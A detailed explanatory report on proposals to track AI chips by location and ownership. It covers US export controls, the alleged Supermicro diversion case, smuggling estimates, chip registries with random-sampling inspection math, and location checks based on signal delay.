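# Proposals for tracking AI chips by location and ownership

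## Why AI chips are hard to trace after sale

AI chips are high-end processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, that companies use to train or run large AI models. US firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the AI chips traded internationally. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or require a licence for it, to keep the most advanced chips out of China and a number of other countries. The government can check a sale when someone applies for a licence, but it is much harder to find out where the chip goes afterwards. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency in charge of the controls has "no reliable way" to tell where chips end up after the first export.

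Since 2023, researchers, legislators and chipmakers have proposed remedies, including ownership registries, location checks that time a chip's replies to distant servers, chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, inspections, and laws that would make some of these measures compulsory. Many of the proposals are meant to help enforce US export controls, which involves one government tracking chips held by foreigners. Others are meant to verify that states are complying with any international agreement to limit AI development. Rival states would then need to check each other's chips, including those that were never exported.

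### From designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures and packages them. A chip, or the unit that contains it, may then make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These trips can provide cover for smuggling. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces smuggling through public records, followed shipments from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing plants, and found that some of the supposedly tested chips went on to Hong Kong.

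Next, a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds the chip into a server. An inspector who wants to identify the goods will then usually be reading a label on the server, not the chip. The server may go to a distributor, then to a reseller, then to the firm that runs the data centre. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that chip designers often do not sell to end users and that each transaction in this chain creates an opportunity for smuggling. He added that US law enforcement finds it harder to notice a diversion or step in because the manufacturing happens outside the United States.

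Each seller of an AI chip knows roughly who its own customer is. The designer knows which server maker bought the chip, and the server maker knows the distributor, but both know only what someone wrote on a form about the reseller's customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended that the government require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which suggests that existing rules did not require this. Data centre operators can also rent the chips to customers unknown to any seller in the chain.

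### What the export controls require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 a seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips, or computers containing them, to about 40 countries. It also needed a licence for shipments anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country on a restricted list. Before the rules changed, Tom's Hardware reported that the US government considered sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China case by case but refused sales of the H100 and the later Blackwell family.

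A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers the United Arab Emirates, unless every firm involved is preapproved (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS chose the first five countries because it sees a heightened risk there of diversion, in which someone moves a legally exported chip to a place or buyer that its export terms do not allow. In those five countries, buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped, how much, and to whom.

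The rule also covers remote access, which means renting computing power over the internet without possessing the chip. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has all the statutory authority it now asserts. Exporters need a licence when they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides companies from China and the other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", the combined computing power of all the chips involved. WilmerHale calls that threshold notably low.

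These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre abroad later begins renting that much capacity to restricted companies, it must obtain authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Exporters are therefore now expected to know a good deal about chips they no longer hold, and their evidence comes mostly from the data centre's own records.

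### How BIS looks for diversion

Feldgoise lists the bureau's sources of information: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer abroad to confirm the goods are where they should be. The aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings, and he does not expect these sources to stop all smuggling.

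Trade data can reveal a problem without identifying the chips involved. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, so a gap like this is only a reason to investigate.

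In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Reuters could not establish how common the practice is. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, it covers only selected shipments under investigation, and the authorities need either a warrant or the company's consent. Nvidia said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Hidden trackers can show where a suspect shipment went, but they don't help trace the far larger number of chips that are not yet under suspicion.

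Limited funding constrains export enforcement. CNAS put the annual BIS budget for this work at about $55 million and compared it with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from three reported cases.

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment describing how a large diversion scheme got past several of these checks. It charges three people: a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The charges are allegations, and the company is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

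The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route to China. The two Supermicro men allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get Supermicro's internal approval for the orders, the accused and the executives prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

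As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment, the accused worked to lift the holds, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. They also placed thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check in December, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummies and their boxes.

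The trick was not new. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines.

These checks all relied on things the buyer could supply, such as a form, a lease, a warehouse or a sticker. Reading a label does not establish where the chip is. Attestation addresses this weakness with a cryptographic proof, signed with a key held inside the chip, that identifies the chip and the software it runs. The case also had a political effect. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that, a week after the indictment, a House committee approved a bill that would require chipmakers to do more against smuggling.

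### Estimates of the total

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published totals are all estimates from models. CNAS assumed two main routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and send on part of the stock. CNAS then ran Monte Carlo simulations, repeatedly drawing each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, at random from a plausible range to get a spread of totals. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably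 unreliable.

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, without naming its source. Two published figures are close to it, but they measure different things. The comparison below comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip can count as several.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
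|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch reduced this figure to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each seems to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

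The three estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Unproven allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for roughly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Above all, the result depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI guesses 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Feldgoise also says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling stays hidden. Several hundred thousand chips over the two years seems a fair estimate, though it could be off by about a factor of two in either direction.

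### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

"Tracking" a chip can mean several things. One is location verification, which covers any method that lets an outside party check where a chip is without taking the owner's word for it. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 onwards, according to reporting that Epoch AI relies on, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 across the company's sites. Location verification could help establish where the other 50,000 or so are.

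Knowing where every chip is would not reveal who owns Megaspeed. A Chinese gaming firm, 7Road, used to own it, and a Singaporean company, Swiftdata, bought it in 2023, but Tom's Hardware reports that Swiftdata's own ownership remains unclear. The problem also arises inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two US-based buyers of these chips have Chinese owners, and that some firms of this kind had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A location check would not flag a chip in a San Jose data centre, whoever owned it. Tracing ownership requires a registry that records who holds each chip and identifies the people behind any shell companies. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central registry.

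Knowing a chip's location and owner does not reveal who is using it. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. A chip there can be in its declared location and have an undisputed owner, yet be used to train a Chinese developer's model. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's smuggling totals exclude remote access because they count only hardware that physically entered China.

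Export enforcement used to depend mainly on where chips were and who owned them, and since November 2026 it has also depended on how they are used. Use would matter most under an international agreement to limit AI development, because a state could break the agreement with chips it bought legally, owns openly and keeps at their declared address.

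## Registries of who owns each chip

Requiring owners to report their AI chips is the most direct way to learn who owns them. A chip registry is a database that records each chip's identifier, owner and declared location, and is updated whenever a chip is transferred. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2023, some to verify a treaty and others to enforce US export controls. The proposals differ on who must report, who keeps the record and what happens when a chip is missing.

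### A directory for inspectors

An early proposal for a chip registry came from work on treaties. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking compliance with agreed limits on training, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs. A company could evade these checks by doing the forbidden training on chips the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposed a "chip owner directory".

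The record starts at the factory, which is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips finely detailed enough for efficient AI training. The plants send wafers, the silicon discs that carry many unfinished chips, to other firms for cutting and packaging. If any disappear on the way, the last holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the record links the chip's unique identifier to that owner, and it must be updated whenever the owner resells the chip or the chip breaks. Shavit expects data-centre operators to do most of the reporting, since they buy most of these chips and are well placed to report transfers.

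The directory covers specialised data-centre chips but not gaming cards. Shavit doesn't name a body to run it and requires only that inspectors and owners all trust it, which would be hard to achieve between the United States and China. If an owner loses many chips, or if chips are destroyed beyond recognition, the inspecting government or an international consortium could investigate whether the owner is hiding them.

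To check an entry, an inspector picks a chip from the directory and the owner has to produce it, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector then reads the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that it can be read electronically or by eye. A match shows that the owner still has the chip.

### Accounting for chips like nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material that states have declared to it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapted its methods to AI chips. Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and the same details for the machines that make such chips. Baker does not include the owner's name in this list. If chips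 went missing, investigators would start with the facility that had declared them, then turn to the facility's owner and the host state.

States would also promise to keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses, plants that destroy old chips, and vehicles travelling between these for a limited time. A large stock of chips anywhere else would be a violation, regardless of its paperwork.

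Baker lists the ways a state might cheat and how inspectors could detect each one. A factory might understate its output, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines, monitor purchases of materials and watch the exits. An operator might falsely claim to have melted down old chips, so inspectors would attend the destruction. A warehouse might claim that the chip an inspector asks to see left the day before, so it would have to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, similar to a rule the IAEA uses. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the secret possession of many chips, but presents the scheme as proof that tested methods could work and states that it is not a policy suggestion.

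### Registries for export enforcement

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, applied the registry to enforcing export controls on chips that China cannot legally import, and paired it with inspections. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* argues for random inspections because BIS officials could never track millions of controlled chips individually, but could check the location of a small random share. The aim is to catch or deter smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer, because the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks.

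*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes an international version of a ledger of chip transfers, an idea it credits to Shavit and to Fist and Grunewald. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a new cutting-edge chip destined for an AI supercomputer, and auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. Chip factories, assembly and test firms, and end users such as cloud companies could help keep the records complete. The proposal does not specify who would hold the ledger, and later proposals disagree about this.

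Each chip would need an identifier that smugglers couldn't remove. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical one during production, though they consider it an open question how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that works as a fingerprint because tiny manufacturing differences make every copy respond differently. Sastry and colleagues are less worried about "ghost chips" made outside the registry by a secret factory, because a plant that can make nearly state-of-the-art chips is so hard to build.

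In 2025 Fist and Grunewald's second paper for CNAS proposed a smaller step, a duty to report exports, re-exports and ownership changes of controlled chips. BIS would receive the notices and keep the record, and CNAS believes that the bureau could create the duty under its existing powers. The proposal has no separate procedure for missing chips, but it accompanies a recommendation that owners outside the United States periodically prove that their chips are not in China. If a chip failed this test, BIS could use the notices to trace it to the exporter and later buyers.

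A notification duty mainly catches people who are careless or only somewhat dishonest. Someone who is about to send servers to China will not file a notice, so the record will still show the previous owner. That record becomes useful when BIS asks the previous owner to show it the chips, but BIS often lacks the list it would need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that licence applications and export filings show how much a buyer has received over time, but not what it holds now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. The one exception is for data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This is already a small registry, though it covers the operators that BIS has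 the most reason to trust.

### Custody from the factory onwards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use a registry as the base for stricter controls. It would be made among states that already cooperate on export controls. In the first phase, every state-of-the-art chip would get a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to the registry. The participating states could also share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs on their territory. Later phases would add a full chain of custody and build security features into the chips.

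*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of the earlier designs. It proposes two linked records so that governments can halt the training of very powerful models. In the first, chipmakers and factories report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. The second is a chain of custody for each finished graphics processor or other AI chip above a threshold of computing power. The manufacturer assigns the chip a cryptographic identifier, and the record logs its serial number, all past owners, location, declared purpose and every transfer between organisations or across borders.

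A new international body would keep this record. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that it might have no formal power over states, in which case it would set standards and issue warnings for national regulators to act on. Customs agencies would compare shipments with the record and seize undeclared chips. Governments could also cut offenders off from firmware updates (changes to the software built into the chip), cloud services, electricity or the internet. Certified auditors would visit large data centres, sometimes unannounced, and software would flag any chip that seemed to be running outside its registered region.

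This scheme provides the strongest response to a missing chip, but it also requires the most information. A chip's owner usually changes only at a sale, while its declared purpose can change every week in a data centre that rents out its machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that the system would have to be automated, because manufacturers make millions of chips a year and the chips are portable and widely used. They warn that without routine checks the system could become merely symbolic.

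### Why a small sample can be enough

A registry's entries are initially unverified, and the people who report them may have a reason to lie. Inspecting a random sample of chips makes the registry credible without checking every chip.

Suppose that a fraction f of the registered chips is missing. An inspector who picks one entry at random will find the chip in its place with probability 1 − f. The probability that n such checks all succeed is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

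1 − (1 − f)^n.

If an owner has secretly sold 500 of 10,000 registered chips, f is 0.05. Ten checks then give a 40 percent chance of finding a missing chip, 60 checks give about 95 percent, and 90 checks give about 99 percent. The formula assumes the same chip can be checked twice, but correcting for this changes the result for 60 checks by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry. Sixty checks would still be enough if 5 percent of a million chips were missing, but inspectors would need about 6,000 for the same confidence if only 500 were missing. Random checks are therefore good at detecting that a company has sold off much of its stock, but much weaker at detecting a few hundred chips missing from the world's supply.

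Published estimates follow this pattern. Baker assumes an extreme case with 2.5 billion AI chips in the world and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if the violation needed 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it needed 100,000. ChinaTalk estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 percent confidence that no one was smuggling chips on a supercomputer scale. By the formula, if each inspection examines one randomly chosen chip, this holds when at least one chip in about 2,200 is missing. That fits ChinaTalk's concern with smuggling of thousands of chips, but it would miss most small-scale smuggling.

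An inspector looking for forbidden training needs to find a chip that both took part and saved a snapshot, so Shavit also accounts for the chance that a chip saved one. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip saves at least one in a 30-day period is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. Shavit then replaces f with this probability multiplied by the share of chips that took part. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that catching a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 checks a year at 90 percent confidence. Catching a run about 30 times larger would take only 771, because the run would have to use many more of the owner's chips.

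### What the sampling formula assumes

The owner must not be able to predict which chips inspectors will ask to see. If inspectors announce the serial numbers a week ahead, the owner can borrow those chips back from whoever has them. Baker therefore recommends short notice and random timing. The holding period also matters, because without it an owner can claim that any chip it can't produce was recently shipped.

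The owner must also be unable to substitute another chip. The Supermicro indictment describes dummy servers with transplanted serial-number stickers, which an inspector who relied on stickers would have counted as present. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, check the labels for signs of tampering, and verify the identity of the company's representatives, since one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If convincing dummies hide half of the gaps, the effective value of f in the example falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of finding a gap with 60 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent.

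The formula also assumes that every draw is independent, but people inspect data centres by visiting a few sites and checking many chips at each, which is much cheaper. Suppose the 10,000 chips are spread equally over 20 sites and all 500 missing ones belong to a single site, which is now empty. Inspectors who choose three sites at random and check 20 chips at each still make 60 checks, but they have only a 15 percent chance of visiting the empty site. A fair sample has to come from the whole list, even if inspectors must travel to a site to check one server.

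Shavit describes how a government could make many firms each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, so that an audit of any single firm would find little. Sampling all the firms as if they were one owner would solve this, but it takes many more checks and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

A discrepancy in the registry doesn't prove smuggling, because chips fail and clerks mistype serial numbers. If 1 percent of the entries in an honest company's registry were wrong, 60 checks would turn up at least one error 45 percent of the time. Inspectors would need a procedure for telling a mistake from an unreported sale, and owners would have to report broken chips promptly.

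A more serious limit is that inspectors sample from the registry, so no sample, however large, will include a chip that its owner never registered. The IAEA had the same problem with nuclear material. According to Baker, its earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. The agency later gained stronger powers to look for secret sites, but it still seems to have relied mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which prompted its investigations of hidden facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

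An international chip registry would probably need similar help. Baker proposes satellite images, monitoring of data-centre equipment purchases, and on-demand inspections of suspicious sites. To help enforce export controls, CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

### Chips sold before the registry began

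Any new registry would start after companies had already sold many chips. In 2023, Shavit counted hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and thought governments might be unable to locate them. Shavit argues that old chips matter less as newer ones overtake them. In the meantime, inspectors cannot rule out any training run small enough to fit on the unregistered chips.

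That floor now looks high. Shavit estimates that a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full capacity for a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 663,000 H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Even a small share of those chips could support a large project, although they are presumably scattered among many owners and no real data centre runs at full capacity. Their owners are also the least likely to report them.

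*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states that had agreed to a treaty could begin tracking existing chips. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras or other monitoring would then show whether any leave. The paper lists this tracking among the measures that need an early start. It works where a government lets inspectors in. For US export enforcement, it would not reach chips already smuggled into China, so a registry would mostly help to prevent further smuggling.

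### Privacy and small buyers

Sastry and colleagues are cautious about their own proposal for an international registry. They say it would significantly expand what governments can see, and they ask what corrupt or oppressive officials might do with it. They also disagree among themselves about whether the measures in their paper would be desirable at all. Commercial secrets raise a related concern. When they discuss a separate measure, reports on how much computing power developers use, they warn that the regulator's files would be a uniquely attractive target for spies. A list of the addresses of every large group of AI chips would surely attract spies too.

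Their main reply is to keep the registry narrow. Governments already track border crossings and many large payments; in the United States, a business must report cash receipts of more than $10,000. If a registry covers only data-centre chips, or only large quantities of them, it reveals little about private individuals. For states that are reluctant to disclose where their data centres are, Baker cites the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. This seems a good answer for a treaty between governments, but it is less reassuring for a company that worries about its competitors.

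Limiting the registry to large quantities would also spare universities and small firms the paperwork. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they account for a small share of data-centre chips. But exempting small purchases would also help smugglers. In one of the two main routes in the CNAS smuggling model, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. If the exemption covered up to ten chips per owner, a hundred shell companies could hold a thousand chips without registering any. Baker says extra measures may be needed to stop individual ownership from becoming a loophole.

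The design in which sellers and resellers report sales partly solves this. A small laboratory that bought one server would file nothing until it sold the server, but the registry would still receive an entry from the seller. Inspectors could then leave small buyers alone unless they saw a pattern in the entries, such as many new companies buying from the same reseller. The drawback is more work for the many resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a handful of large distributors that supply a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, and conclude that following every chip's complete paper trail would not be feasible. They suggest tracing the documents for a random sample instead, mainly to check that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

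### Shell companies and ownership screening

Even a registry with no errors can fail to show who controls a chip. Both of the Chinese-owned buyers that CBS News identified are Californian companies. One of them, RiCloud AI, is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. RiCloud AI became an official Nvidia partner within ten weeks of being incorporated and later gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to chips. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

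RiCloud AI signed a $120 million deal to lease 300 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to a company in Taiwan that was best known for selling whisky. A registry that recorded only the buyer's name and address would correctly list RiCloud AI as an American owner, but it might not show the lease. A duty to report ownership transfers would not apply, because a lease doesn't change the owner. To follow the servers, the registry would also have to record their location and the firm operating them.

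The second company, Aivres, builds servers. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. A New York Times analysis cited by CBS News found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to customers in Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. Its chips went to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed, that provide cloud services to the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance. A registry search for "Inspur" would have missed these sales unless the entry for Aivres named its parent.

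Nvidia's accounts show how much a list of customers' locations can depend on which address it uses. The company used to sort its sales by the customer's billing address. When it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales were attributed to firms based in China. Much of this may have been legal, since Nvidia can sell less powerful products there without a special licence.

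Avellar and Grunewald argue for combining paperwork checks with stronger "know your customer" checks, in which sellers establish who their customers really are. Sellers would use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public information for links to restricted companies. Accredited auditors could review whether sellers had done this properly. Sellers could also check whether a customer's declared use of the chips fits its normal line of business. An order for AI servers from a whisky importer, for example, would probably fail this check.

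Public filings can reveal a good deal about ownership. C4ADS examined company ownership data for the CBS News investigation, and Yuxing is a listed company. Owners who try harder to hide would be harder to find, as the case of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's owner, suggests. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks as an established method of medium effectiveness. They add that the checks can screen a buyer before export but can't monitor buyers continuously.

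When Swiftdata bought Megaspeed, Megaspeed's chips could stay where they were, under the same name in every record. No chips were transferred, so nothing would have prompted a new check. To help close this gap, a registry would have to require owners to report changes in their own ownership, and its keeper would have to repeat the screening from time to time. None of the proposals from 2023 to 2025 sets out such a rule. It would make the registry more expensive to run, but without it an investor could acquire thousands of registered chips by buying the company that holds them.

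### How feasible a registry is

Scher and Thiergart, who assessed a wide range of methods for verifying a treaty between states such as the United States and China, are fairly optimistic about the practicality of registries. Most of the methods they studied need years of research and development, but states could immediately start declaring chips, counting them in person and installing cameras. Remote checks that time a chip's replies would require less access but probably better protection against tampering.

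They also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across several places, mean that many small sites could do the work of a large one. Chips come from a narrow supply chain that states can monitor. A registry therefore depends on monitoring that supply chain well. If smugglers can remove chips before anyone counts them, inspectors will later verify an incomplete list.

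The political side is harder. Scher and Thiergart assume committed support from the main governments, and they acknowledge that inspectors may have difficulty getting the access they need. They expect this to be easier if the chips are concentrated in a few countries, for example because of export controls, since fewer governments would have to agree. For US enforcement, BIS can require reports from exporters, but Avellar and Grunewald note that inspecting chips in a foreign company's data centre, or reading its records, may be impractical without a formal arrangement with the government there. The United States could therefore set up the reporting part of a registry fairly quickly, but the inspections needed to make it trustworthy would depend on agreements with the countries where the chips are.

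## Locating a chip by signal delay

If a chip is connected to the internet, an outside party can check the location declared in a registry without sending an inspector. Delay-based location verification times the chip's replies to servers at known places, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Some authors call it ping-based, because a ping is a short message that one computer sends another to time the reply. The trusted servers are called landmark servers, or landmarks, and the time between sending a message and receiving the reply is the round-trip time.

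Later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024). In it, Brass and Aarne present the method as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, and they say it would not let anyone invasively monitor a chip on their own initiative.

### GPS, nearby networks and delay

Brass and Aarne compare three ways of locating a device. In the most familiar, the device works out its own position from satellite signals, as a phone does with GPS, and reports it. This is accurate to between about 3 and 100 metres. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so an attacker can broadcast imitations. One research team did this with about $200 of equipment. Another, from the University of Texas at Austin, steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Satellite signals also often fail to get through the walls of data centres, according to AI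 Frontiers. Receivers that resist false signals typically need several antennas or other extra parts, which AI chips have little room for.

A device's position can also be inferred from the networks around it, such as mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi routers, or from its internet address. In good conditions this is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. The method relies on public systems that have long been abused, and one researcher built a working attack for less than $120. The chip would typically need an antenna, and somebody would have to maintain a map of the transmitters. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, says Google's map of Wi-Fi hotspots from several years ago is now quite obsolete. He expects this kind of tracking to be very expensive and thinks people who want to keep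 using their devices could easily defeat it.

Timing a chip's replies is much less precise. Brass and Aarne put its typical precision at 10 to 1,000 km, although the best recent algorithms have achieved median errors below 10 km with many well-placed landmarks. They still prefer this method because it is the hardest of the three to fake, since the chip and the landmark exchange cryptographically protected messages that cannot travel faster than light. It also probably needs no new hardware. Export enforcement mostly depends on which country a chip is in, so an error of a hundred kilometres often doesn't matter.

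Brass and Aarne's preference for delay measurements over GPS depends on who might cheat. GPS would probably be enough for a US technology company that badly wants to avoid a scandal. Brass and Aarne are more concerned about shell companies and large foreign firms that would spend heavily on cheating as long as nobody caught them. They don't expect delay measurements to stop a hostile state that doesn't care about being caught, but they think the checks would make its smuggling more expensive and sometimes expose it.

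### How a reply time limits distance

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark sends a message to a chip and receives the reply t milliseconds later. The message and the reply together can have covered at most 200t km. The chip is at the far end of that journey, so its distance d from the landmark can be at most half as much:

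d ≤ 200t / 2 = 100t

Brass and Aarne use the equivalent rule D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way time. The round trip is easier to measure because only the landmark needs a reliable clock, and the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The bound holds even if the signal takes a winding route or returns by a different one, because each leg must be at least as long as the straight line between the landmark and the chip. Detours, congestion and the chip's processing time all increase t, so they can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

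An owner might register a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. If the landmark receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, but it could also be in Jakarta, which is less than 1,000 km from Singapore.

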